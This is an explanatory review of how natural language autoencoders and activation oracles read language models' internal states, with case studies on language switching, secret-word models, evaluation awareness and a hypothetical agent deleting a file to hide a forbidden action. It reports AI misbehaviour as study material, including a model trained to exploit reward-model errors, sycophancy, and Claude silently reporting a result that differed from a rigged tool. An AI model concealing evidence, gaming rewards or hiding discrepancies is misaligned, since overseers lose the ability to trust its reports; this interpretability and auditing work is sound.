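Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

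Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for clues to the user's "real" language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

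The switch was visible without an NLA, and someone might have searched the training data anyway. But the descriptions made the search much narrower by showing that the language was already present before any plausible cue. An investigator could have asked an oracle what the model took the user's first language to be, but only after forming most of the theory. The word "Russian" is also stronger evidence in an unprompted description than in an answer to a question about Russian, because the verbalizer had no such hint. Anthropic has used unprompted descriptions to look for hidden objectives and unverbalized evaluation awareness as well.

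The evidence is weaker for exactly what the model believed. "The user's first language is Russian" and "the reply should be in Russian" are different propositions, and the model could have learned either one from the faulty examples. The champagne test and the training data both support the claim that the model represented Russian early on, but they don't show whether it represented the first proposition, the second, or both.

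### Does a good reconstruction show that a description is true?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Such a description may still contain false claims, although these should lead the reconstructor to the wrong activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this expectation when they deleted single claims about the text. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the results were noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. We would expect this pattern if reconstruction depends on how close claims are to the subject, with true claims usually the closest.

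In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction requires a description only to identify an activation, not to explain what it does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about which words the state responds to may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, we could delete the claim about softening bad news without making the reconstruction worse. We could also replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructor's guess.

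In their other example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model got from the question to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas from each phrase would score them equally. A causal intervention can test the explanation directly. When researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

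The argument matters most for motives. Suppose two descriptions of the agent that deleted a file both include the file and the deletion, but one adds a wish to tidy up and the other a wish to hide evidence. Reconstruction may depend mostly on the details they share, so their scores could be close even though the investigator wants to know which motive is right.

One could reply that the motive must leave some trace in the activation, so that a good enough score would require the description to get it right. Denamganaï proves that even a perfect score can't guarantee this. Take any NLA and swap the words "Russian" and "Korean" in everything the verbalizer writes. Then have the reconstructor swap them back before it starts. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, then

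(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. The two swaps cancel out, so every reconstruction stays the same and so does the FVE. But anyone reading the descriptions would now think that the model took the Russian speaker to be Korean. The same trick works for "tidy up" and "hide evidence". The warm start and the penalty make such a neat swap unlikely in practice, and Denamganaï acknowledges that truth and reconstruction could still go together in the NLAs that training actually produces. Whether they do is a matter for experiment.

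### Rebuilding activations from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner trained another NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false statements for its warm start. They told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write false statements related to them. Claude Opus 4.8 later checked the claims in each NLA's descriptions against the text.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
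|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on falsehoods eventually reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary NLA, though nearly everything it wrote remained false. The ordinary NLA became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. The NLA trained on falsehoods probably did well partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it made up the rest. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

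These figures come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, but its FVE is only 0.61, so the comparison is not evidence that a higher FVE means more truthful claims.

The July 2026 tests on maths problems also checked more directly whether descriptions could be guessed without access to the activations. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the text of each problem and some sample descriptions, and had it invent descriptions in the same style. The best of ten invented descriptions could lead to a reconstruction as accurate as the one from the verbalizer's own description. A single invented description usually did worse, so the verbalizer's descriptions contained information that a guess tends to miss. But the writer of a high-scoring description may still have worked out the model's reasoning from the problem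 alone.

Dingeto replaced single claims with false alternatives instead of inventing whole descriptions. Of 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen NLA, only about 2% made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends more on the gist of a description than on its details.

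Denamganaï's experiments are consistent with this. Each test included one true account of a conversation and eight false ones. A score of 0% matched a judge working from an unrelated description, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. When the false accounts came from other conversations, several methods using Qwen's NLA scored between 58% and 74%. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed, a language model reading the NLA's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

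Reconstruction training does improve descriptions in some ways. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and tested whether the descriptions distinguished sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The descriptions got better at this as training went on. But unsupported claims and writing faults also increased, and an index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Since the index and FVE both rise during training, the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

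Lek and colleagues also show that squared error can fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must make a single guess, and left and right cancel out, so its average squared error is 2 whatever it guesses, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. "Horizontal" then helps because it rules out directions that the noisy copy alone does not. On the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims. But its reward still depends on predicting activations, so it can also favour a false claim that improves the prediction.

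### The authors' replies and limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and checking the hypotheses they suggest with other methods, as they did in their case studies. They don't treat reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They do see some reasons to trust a verbalizer more than the target model's answer to a follow-up question. Training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation as fully as possible, so it may report something that the target model would hide. It also receives one activation rather than the whole conversation, so it has less material for drawing its own conclusions.

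But the researchers accept that a verbalizer could still add its own inferences, as an oracle can. They can't trace a claim back to the part of the activation that led to it. An NLA also reads only one layer, and some information may exist in a form that a model can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be unable to describe that input.

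Šekrst and Geld agree that every hypothesis should be checked, but they point out that checking is easiest where it is least needed. In the Russian case, the researchers could search the training data. If a description attributes a secret goal to a model, there may be nothing comparable to check it against. Šekrst and Geld propose splitting each description into two fields, one for what identifies the activation and one for what the activation is supposed to do, and marking everything in the second as a hypothesis until it passes a causal test. "Russian" would go in the first field, and "the model is answering in Russian because it thinks that is the user's first language" in the second.

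## How should the questions be chosen, and which answers accepted?

When an NLA description suggests that an agent deleted a file to hide something, an investigator will want to ask an activation oracle whether this is true. The answer will depend on how the question is worded and which activations the oracle receives, so the investigator should decide on the questions, the activations and the standard for accepting an answer before looking at any results.

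### Open questions, lists of options and yes-or-no questions

| Format | Example | What it can discover | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | What does the model take this file to be? | Anything the oracle can put into words | That the model has a view about the file |
| Multiple choice | Is the file a backup, a temporary file, a log or none of these? | One of the listed answers | The candidates, but not which one the investigator suspects |
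| Yes or no | Does the model think the file is a log of its own actions? | Whether one proposition holds | The suspected answer |

Only an open question can reveal something nobody suspected. A specific answer to such a question is also unlikely to be right by luck, whereas a guess is right half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time with four options. But open answers are often too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites tests by Arya Jakkli and colleagues in which this was true of about half of an oracle's free-text answers. Very general requests also suit oracles less than they suit NLAs. Denamganaï gave an oracle one such request, with no hint of what to look for, and found its answers somewhat less useful than an NLA's descriptions for identifying the true account of a conversation.

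Even an open question can reveal a lot. On the Taboo task, Karvonen and colleagues asked "What is the secret word in this text?", which tells the oracle that there is a secret word. Their 21% success rate therefore applies to an investigator who already knows the model is hiding a word.

A list of options makes it easier for an oracle to report what it has detected. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles on Taboo models with 20 possible secret words. In free text, the oracles named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. When they had to pick from the list, they were right 53% to 65% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were words that weren't on the list, such as "secret" and "password", and the oracles often took them from the question. Jakkli and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in a smaller test, with 15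 questions about why a reasoning model was about to change course. With four options, their oracle scored 66%, against 47% for a language model that saw only the few words the activations came from, a difference of only about three answers.

If the right answer isn't on the list, an oracle that has to choose will pick a wrong one. Adding "none of these" helps only if the oracle picks it when all the other options are wrong. An investigator can check this by taking a question whose answer they know and leaving that answer off the list.

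Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, because many oracles have a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83 because its score for "yes" tended to be higher when "yes" was correct, though not high enough to exceed its score for "no". It is therefore better to record the gap between the two scores and set the cut-off using cases with known answers. The bias may come from the underlying language models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Braun, with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions, which found that language models lean towards "no" in English, while people tend to lean towards "yes".

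The format of the question matters for self-reports too. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the invented biographies of 100 people. The models were right more than 80% of the time when asked an open question about a person's favourite sport, but about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when asked whether it was hockey. An investigator who used only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that the models hadn't learned the facts.

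### How much the wording changes

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo then gave activations from 16 of these replies to an oracle, including activations from the words that stated the recommendation. An oracle that worked at all should have been able to report that recommendation.

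| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

Only the wording changed. If Jo had asked just the first question, Jo would probably have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer. So when an oracle finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is there, unless the same wording has worked on a case where there was something to find.

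Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles from NLAs and found that even simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 points. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second is easier to answer, but it already names a possible motive.

Published scores tend to reflect favourable wordings. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. This is a fair way to compare methods, but someone investigating a real incident has no validation prompts with known answers and will probably do somewhat worse. The effect can grow as researchers try more versions. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the best of 18 ways to read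 an oracle's answers had a median AUROC of 0.632. An untrained copy of the model reached 0.580 when the researchers chose the best of the same 18 ways for it.

### Why an unprompted mention is stronger evidence

An answer is evidence for a belief to the extent that it is more likely when the model has the belief than when it doesn't:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | belief present) ÷ P(answer | belief absent)

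Suppose an investigator initially gives a 2% chance that the model that replied in Russian to an English message believed the user was Russian. Asked directly whether the model had this belief, an oracle might answer "yes" 80% of the time if it did, and 30% of the time if it didn't, since the question itself suggests "Russian". A "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the chance to about 5%. An NLA might mention Russian in only 30% of its descriptions if the belief is present, but in 0.5% if it is absent, since it could have mentioned thousands of other things. One mention multiplies the odds by 60 and raises the chance to 55%.

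These invented rates also illustrate a benefit of leading questions. With the same figures, a "no" from the oracle would lower the chance from 2% to 0.6%, while an NLA description that didn't mention Russian would lower it only to 1.4%. An NLA description has room for only a few points and may leave out a belief that the model has.

An oracle's "no" is informative only if the oracle can report the belief. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from Taboo models. In one set of tests, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles that Fornasiere and colleagues tested similarly failed to report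 the fixation they shared with their base model.

### Asking in both orders

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* averages the score gap over both orders of the options, which corrects for an oracle's preference for one position. Suppose "evaluation" beats "deployment" by 1.8 when it comes first but loses by 0.6 when it comes second. The average is (1.8 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.6 in favour of "evaluation". The order moves the gap by 1.2 in each direction, twice the effect of the activations. Asking only once would give "evaluation" or "deployment" depending on the order.

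Averaging doesn't remove the oracle's preference for a particular word. When Jo gave the oracle activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic, and asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive, 19 of the 23 usable answers were "drive", so "walk" was the more informative answer. Given activations from just before the model's recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 for the unrelated texts. An investigator who records scores can subtract the preference instead. If the average gap on unrelated texts is 0.5 in favour of "evaluation", subtracting it from the 0.6 above leaves 0.1.

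With four options, there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each option in each position once.

### Which layer and which tokens

No single layer depth works for every model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested every layer of four Taboo models to see where an oracle could recover the secret word.

| Target model | Where the word was readable, as a share of the model's depth |
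|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% to 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% to 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50% to 95% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% to 91% |

The ranges for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.6-27B don't overlap. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

The right layer can also depend on what the investigator is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. This had given it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models and their biases. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but never reward models, so an investigator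 using only that layer would have found the habits and missed the goal that connected them.

Karvonen and colleagues found that giving an oracle every token in the prompt worked best on every task except Taboo, where the single marker that opens the model's turn worked better. They recommend using the whole sequence when the alternatives can't be tested. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation alone to 2.10 with the last 50. But a longer stretch also gives the oracle more text to recover and answer from, so the whole sequence is better for finding a lead than for confirming one.

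To explain a decision, an investigator should also analyze the activations from before and after it separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. If Claude had planned to deceive the user, we would expect such references earlier too, so the researchers concluded that it had merely registered the mismatch. If they had pooled the descriptions from the whole reply, they could have mistaken the references to deception for evidence of a motive.

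### Rules for accepting an answer

Control questions catch an oracle that agrees with everything. *Latent Introspection* lists some for testing a model's self-reports: 16 questions whose answer is always no ("Is Australia larger than Asia?") and 8 whose answer is always yes. For an oracle, control questions are better when they closely resemble the real question. Someone who asks whether the model thinks the file is a log should also ask whether it thinks the file is a holiday photo.

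Asking the same question without activations shows how much of the answer comes from the question. In the Taboo tests, an oracle without activations receives the same input for all 20 models, so it can't be right more than one time in 20. In a real case, where nobody knows the right answer, an answer that stays the same without activations is no evidence about the model. The swap test of Bauer and colleagues is stricter, because it gives the oracle activations from a different context and checks whether the answer changes.

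Another filter is to ask repeatedly and accept an answer only if most of the repeats agree. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each activation and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed, so the filter also discarded about three fifths of the correct answers. When a claim recurs across different tokens, it is harder to attribute to a quirk of a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's true claims about a text recur at neighbouring tokens more often than its false ones.

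Still, requiring an answer to appear at a majority of tokens would be a mistake. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve Taboo models. The NLAs' descriptions named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so a majority rule would have rejected the right word for every model.

The opposite extreme is to accept a belief if it appears anywhere. To measure unverbalized evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged the description of any one of them. If each token has a false-alarm rate of *p* and the errors are independent, the rate for the transcript is

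1 − (1 − p)^50

If a transcript is flagged whenever any of 50 tokens is flagged, and errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per token becomes 4.9% per transcript, and a rate of 1% becomes 39.5%. Requiring two flagged tokens would lower the second figure to 8.9%, and requiring three would lower it to 1.4%. But the errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and one misleading phrase can affect several. The 4.9% and 39.5% figures would then be too high, but requiring a second or third flagged token would also help less, unless the tokens are far apart.

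The researchers called their rule arbitrary and checked it on ordinary transcripts. It flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rule can also miss cases. On a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, Claude wrote about being tested more often than the NLA method detected it, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long.

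The grader needs checking too. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. If the other 3% were all false alarms and the grader made them at the same rate on ordinary transcripts, the any-of-50 rule would flag 78% of those transcripts. The coding sessions show that the actual rate must be far lower. A sample of 186 is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a rule that depends on a rate that low needs a test on whole transcripts. Jo required in advance that a grader agree with people 95% of the time. A simple pattern-matching program failed badly on new cases, and Jo replaced it with a language model that agreed with people on 62 of 64. Jo also dropped one of the planned measurements because the grader reached only 82.8% agreement on it.

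### A protocol for one decision

Suppose an agent has deleted a file, and an investigator suspects that the file recorded something the agent wasn't allowed to do. The investigator prepares one question about whether the agent believed the file recorded this and another about whether it deleted the file to hide it, since "Why is the agent hiding the evidence?" would assume both.

| | Belief | Goal |
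|---|---|---|
| Open question | What does the model take this file to be? | What is the model trying to achieve? |
| Options | A temporary file; a backup; a record of its own actions; none of these | Finish the user's task; free up space; keep someone from seeing the file; none of these |
| Cases with known answers | Runs in which the agent has just read a file whose contents are obvious | Runs of a model organism trained to conceal files without any instruction to do so |

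The investigator starts with cases whose answers are known, and uses them to choose the layer and drop any wording that fails. As with training probes, these cases are harder to find for goals than for beliefs. Telling an ordinary model to hide files would only test whether the method can detect an instruction, rather than a goal.

Next, the investigator reads NLA descriptions and asks the open questions, using activations from before the delete command. The investigator adds any new possibilities these turn up to the list of options, then keeps the list fixed. For the multiple-choice questions, the investigator picks five tokens spread over the text before the command and asks about each one with the options in four orders, which gives 20 answers. The investigator uses two wordings, and repeats everything without activations and with activations from a run in which the agent deleted a file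 that really was temporary.

The rule, written down beforehand, is to accept an option if it gets at least 16 of the 20 answers with both wordings and no more than 8 in either control. Suppose the top options do as follows:

| | First wording | Second wording | Most in the run without activations | Most in the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: a record of its own actions | 18 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
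| Goal: keep someone from seeing the file | 16 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The investigator accepts the belief, but must still test whether the agent would have acted differently without it before using it to explain the deletion. The report should give the goal as undetermined, because the oracle chose concealment half the time without any activations, so the list of options probably suggested that answer. Had the investigator used only the first wording and no controls, the goal would have been accepted. To learn more, the investigator could ask the same questions about another decision, in which hiding a record would take up space instead of freeing it.

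## When is a reader guessing?

The controls in the deleted-file protocol showed that an oracle had taken its answer from the list of options. A reader can also produce a convincing answer by recovering nearby text, relying on prior knowledge, being too vague to be wrong, or inventing detail. Each needs its own control, because an answer that passes the test for one can fail the test for another. Much of the evidence comes from *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, in which Arya Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles for Qwen3 models.

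### Recovering the nearby text

Suppose "audit.log" appears in the agent's transcript just before the delete command, and an oracle reports that the agent believed the file was a log. The oracle may have detected a belief, or it may only have used the activations to recover the word "log", which the investigator could have read in the transcript. This kind of text inversion is hard to spot because a model's beliefs usually agree with what it has just read.

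One control is to put the same question to a model that sees the text but no activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) reports this control for six kinds of factual question from earlier tests of readers, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a LatentQA reader and an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, LatentQA averaged 61%, the text-only copy 68% and Patchscopes 27%.

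Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations and gave its imperfect copies to an ordinary Llama. The Llama also scored about 64% on average, so enough of the text could be recovered from the activations to account for the LatentQA reader's success. This doesn't prove that the reader worked the same way. Still, questions about currencies were never a good test of whether it can detect a belief, and a high score on them is no evidence that it can.

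A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the model's state. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that left out necessary facts. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 short stretches of reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted both versions and contained no clue about which one the model had read. When they gave an oracle the activations from the same words in both versions, its classification was the same in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

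This test assumes that the model's state differed between the two settings in a way the oracle should have reported. If the model hadn't noticed that a fact was missing, "nothing is missing" would have been an accurate report of its belief in both settings. The false alarms count against the oracle whether or not the assumption holds.

The researchers also asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to change course, at about 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words at the point of reading the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly,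 the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that point, so some of the remaining 5% may also be text inversion.

Text inversion is sometimes obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles to reproduce the preceding text, using two or three million examples, and then to answer questions. In one test, these oracles ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding text. NLA descriptions also occasionally quote whole sentences from the passage, though the descriptions are too short to reproduce a long passage.

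### Answering from the reader's own knowledge

A reader is a capable language model with its own knowledge. Some Chinese models have learned about events such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what Qwen3 was hiding when it gave a censored reply. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned about the same events. When the researchers asked again without giving the oracle any activations, it revealed the censored information more readily. Training it to answer questions had apparently made it less likely to refuse, so its correct answers were no evidence about the state of the model it was supposed to be reading.

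A more direct control gives the reader knowledge that the target model lacks. Li and colleagues taught a LatentQA reader the biographies of invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never seen the biographies. A reader that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored about zero. This one averaged 27%, with scores from 12% to 45% depending on the question. When the target had learned the biographies too, the average was 24%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of both figures. But the score did not rise when the target had learned the biographies, as it should have if the reader had been drawing on the target's knowledge.

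This is a particular problem for explaining bad decisions, because an investigator often wants to know whether the model had a false belief. Suppose the agent deleted a configuration file because it mistook it for a temporary file. A reader that knows what such files are for may report that the agent recognized it as a configuration file. The report would be wrong about what the agent believed, and would make a mistake look deliberate.

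### Answers too vague to be wrong

The answer "The model is considering what to do with the file" is true of almost any agent about to delete a file. Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 answers about a model's reasoning on problems in geometry, physics, logic and other subjects, and Claude Opus judged 49.4% of them vague or generic. An investigator who marks answers only as right or wrong may count many of the vague ones as right.

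The control is to check whether the answer also fits a similar case in which the truth is different. Lek and colleagues do this with their near-twin passages about Alice and Bob. A language model answers "Who lent the book?" from an NLA description alone, and the score is

separation = log(P(correct answer | the passage's own description) ÷ P(correct answer | its twin's description))

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero, because it supports both answers equally. For three open models, the average separation was 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start and rose to 1.2 to 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. A separation of 1.2 means the correct answer is about 3.3 times as probable with the passage's own description, and 2.4 means about 11 times. So the descriptions become more specific, at least about the text.

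### Inventing details

Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model wrote them. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as "10" and "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. Either number might look plausible for a single problem, and only a comparison across problems shows that the predictions don't depend on the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find an oracle's inventions harder to recognize than an NLA's, because the question put to the oracle gives it something to build a story around. When they asked an oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently described how users choose memorable brand names.

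Anyone can check many of the claims in an NLA description against the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

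More training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and in small open models the rate rose. Lek and colleagues also checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. These claims made up more than half of the words in the descriptions. Yet a language model given only a description picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

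In one of their examples, the passage gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description conveyed that someone's real name was being given, but offered three different names, all wrong. It would help a reader find the subject of the passage but mislead anyone looking for the name. The percentages may overstate how much is false, since a correct guess about what comes next could count as unsupported.

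An investigator can apply the same rules of thumb to the deleted file, giving more weight to "hiding something" when it is repeated over many tokens than to a single mention of a specific person the agent is hiding it from. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these rules only on claims about the text, and nobody can check a claim about a motive against the passage that way.

### Where readers found something real

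The oracles in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* succeeded at some tasks. The clearest success was detecting that a model had been steered towards talking like a pirate. At a low steering strength, the model's text hardly changed, and a language model that read only the text failed to detect the steering. The oracle detected it, so it can't have relied on the words. The oracle also had the small advantage on multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier. It scored about 45% on predicting the previous token in a chain of thought, compared with 19.5% for a model that saw only the text at the point of reading, but text inversion depends on this same skill.

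Some of the failures may be less severe than they look. In one test, a model changed its answer to suit the user, then defended the new answer without mentioning the user's preference. The oracle detected this with an AUROC of 0.60, but the test had only 20 cases. Bauer and colleagues, who got a much higher AUROC in their own sycophancy test, attribute such poor results largely to Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "no". That tendency needn't affect AUROC, so the small sample may explain more of the difference.

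NLAs provide better evidence that a reader can add to the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it saw a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text. The text must have contained the clues, because the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered well from it. But Qwen's activations contained conclusions that Qwen didn't give when asked, and the NLA put them into words.

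Bazzani and Mossing had less success when they tested whether NLA descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores improved early in training and then levelled off, even when the NLA received more activations. They cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other methods gave no advantage over the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

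### Does an oracle's confidence mean anything?

An investigator could ignore guesses if the oracle gave low confidence to them. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the group) · |share correct − average confidence|

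where the sum runs over the groups. An oracle that was always 100% confident but right 22% of the time would have an error of 0.78. A low error isn't enough, though. An oracle that gave every answer 22% confidence would have an error of zero, and an investigator still couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures that ability.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (May 2026) compares five ways to get a confidence score on the Taboo task with 20 possible words. The nearby text never contains the secret word, so text inversion can only produce a wrong answer.

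| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.562 to 0.783 | 0.404 to 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high", out of five labels | 0.069 to 0.425 | 0.635 to 0.813 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.037 to 0.255 | 0.666 to 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.057 to 0.177 | 0.724 to 0.887 |
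| Probability of the answer when the oracle must choose from the 20 words | 0.078 to 0.131 | 0.922 to 0.959 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. The confidence an oracle writes down is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. When it was sampled 20 times, 75% of the samples agreed with the right answer and 10% with the wrong one. The oracle's output probabilities therefore contain information about its reliability that its written number does not.

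When the oracle had to choose from the list of 20 candidates, the most confident half of its answers were right at least nine times out of ten. But an investigator looking for an unknown goal has no list that is sure to include it. Researchers can use agreement without a list, and they can tune it with only five secret words that they already know.

Correcting confidence scores with known answers works less well on new secrets. For Qwen3-8B, one such correction reduced the calibration error of the answer's probability to 0.018 when the test used the same secret words as the correction, but the error was 0.128 when the test used other words. Nobody has known examples of a hidden goal, so the scores are more useful there for deciding which answers to check first than as probabilities.

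Agreement also measures only how consistent an oracle is. An oracle's answers will agree if it always recovers the same nearby word or always draws on the same fact from its own training. High confidence therefore can't replace the controls for text inversion and the reader's own knowledge.

### Blind spots

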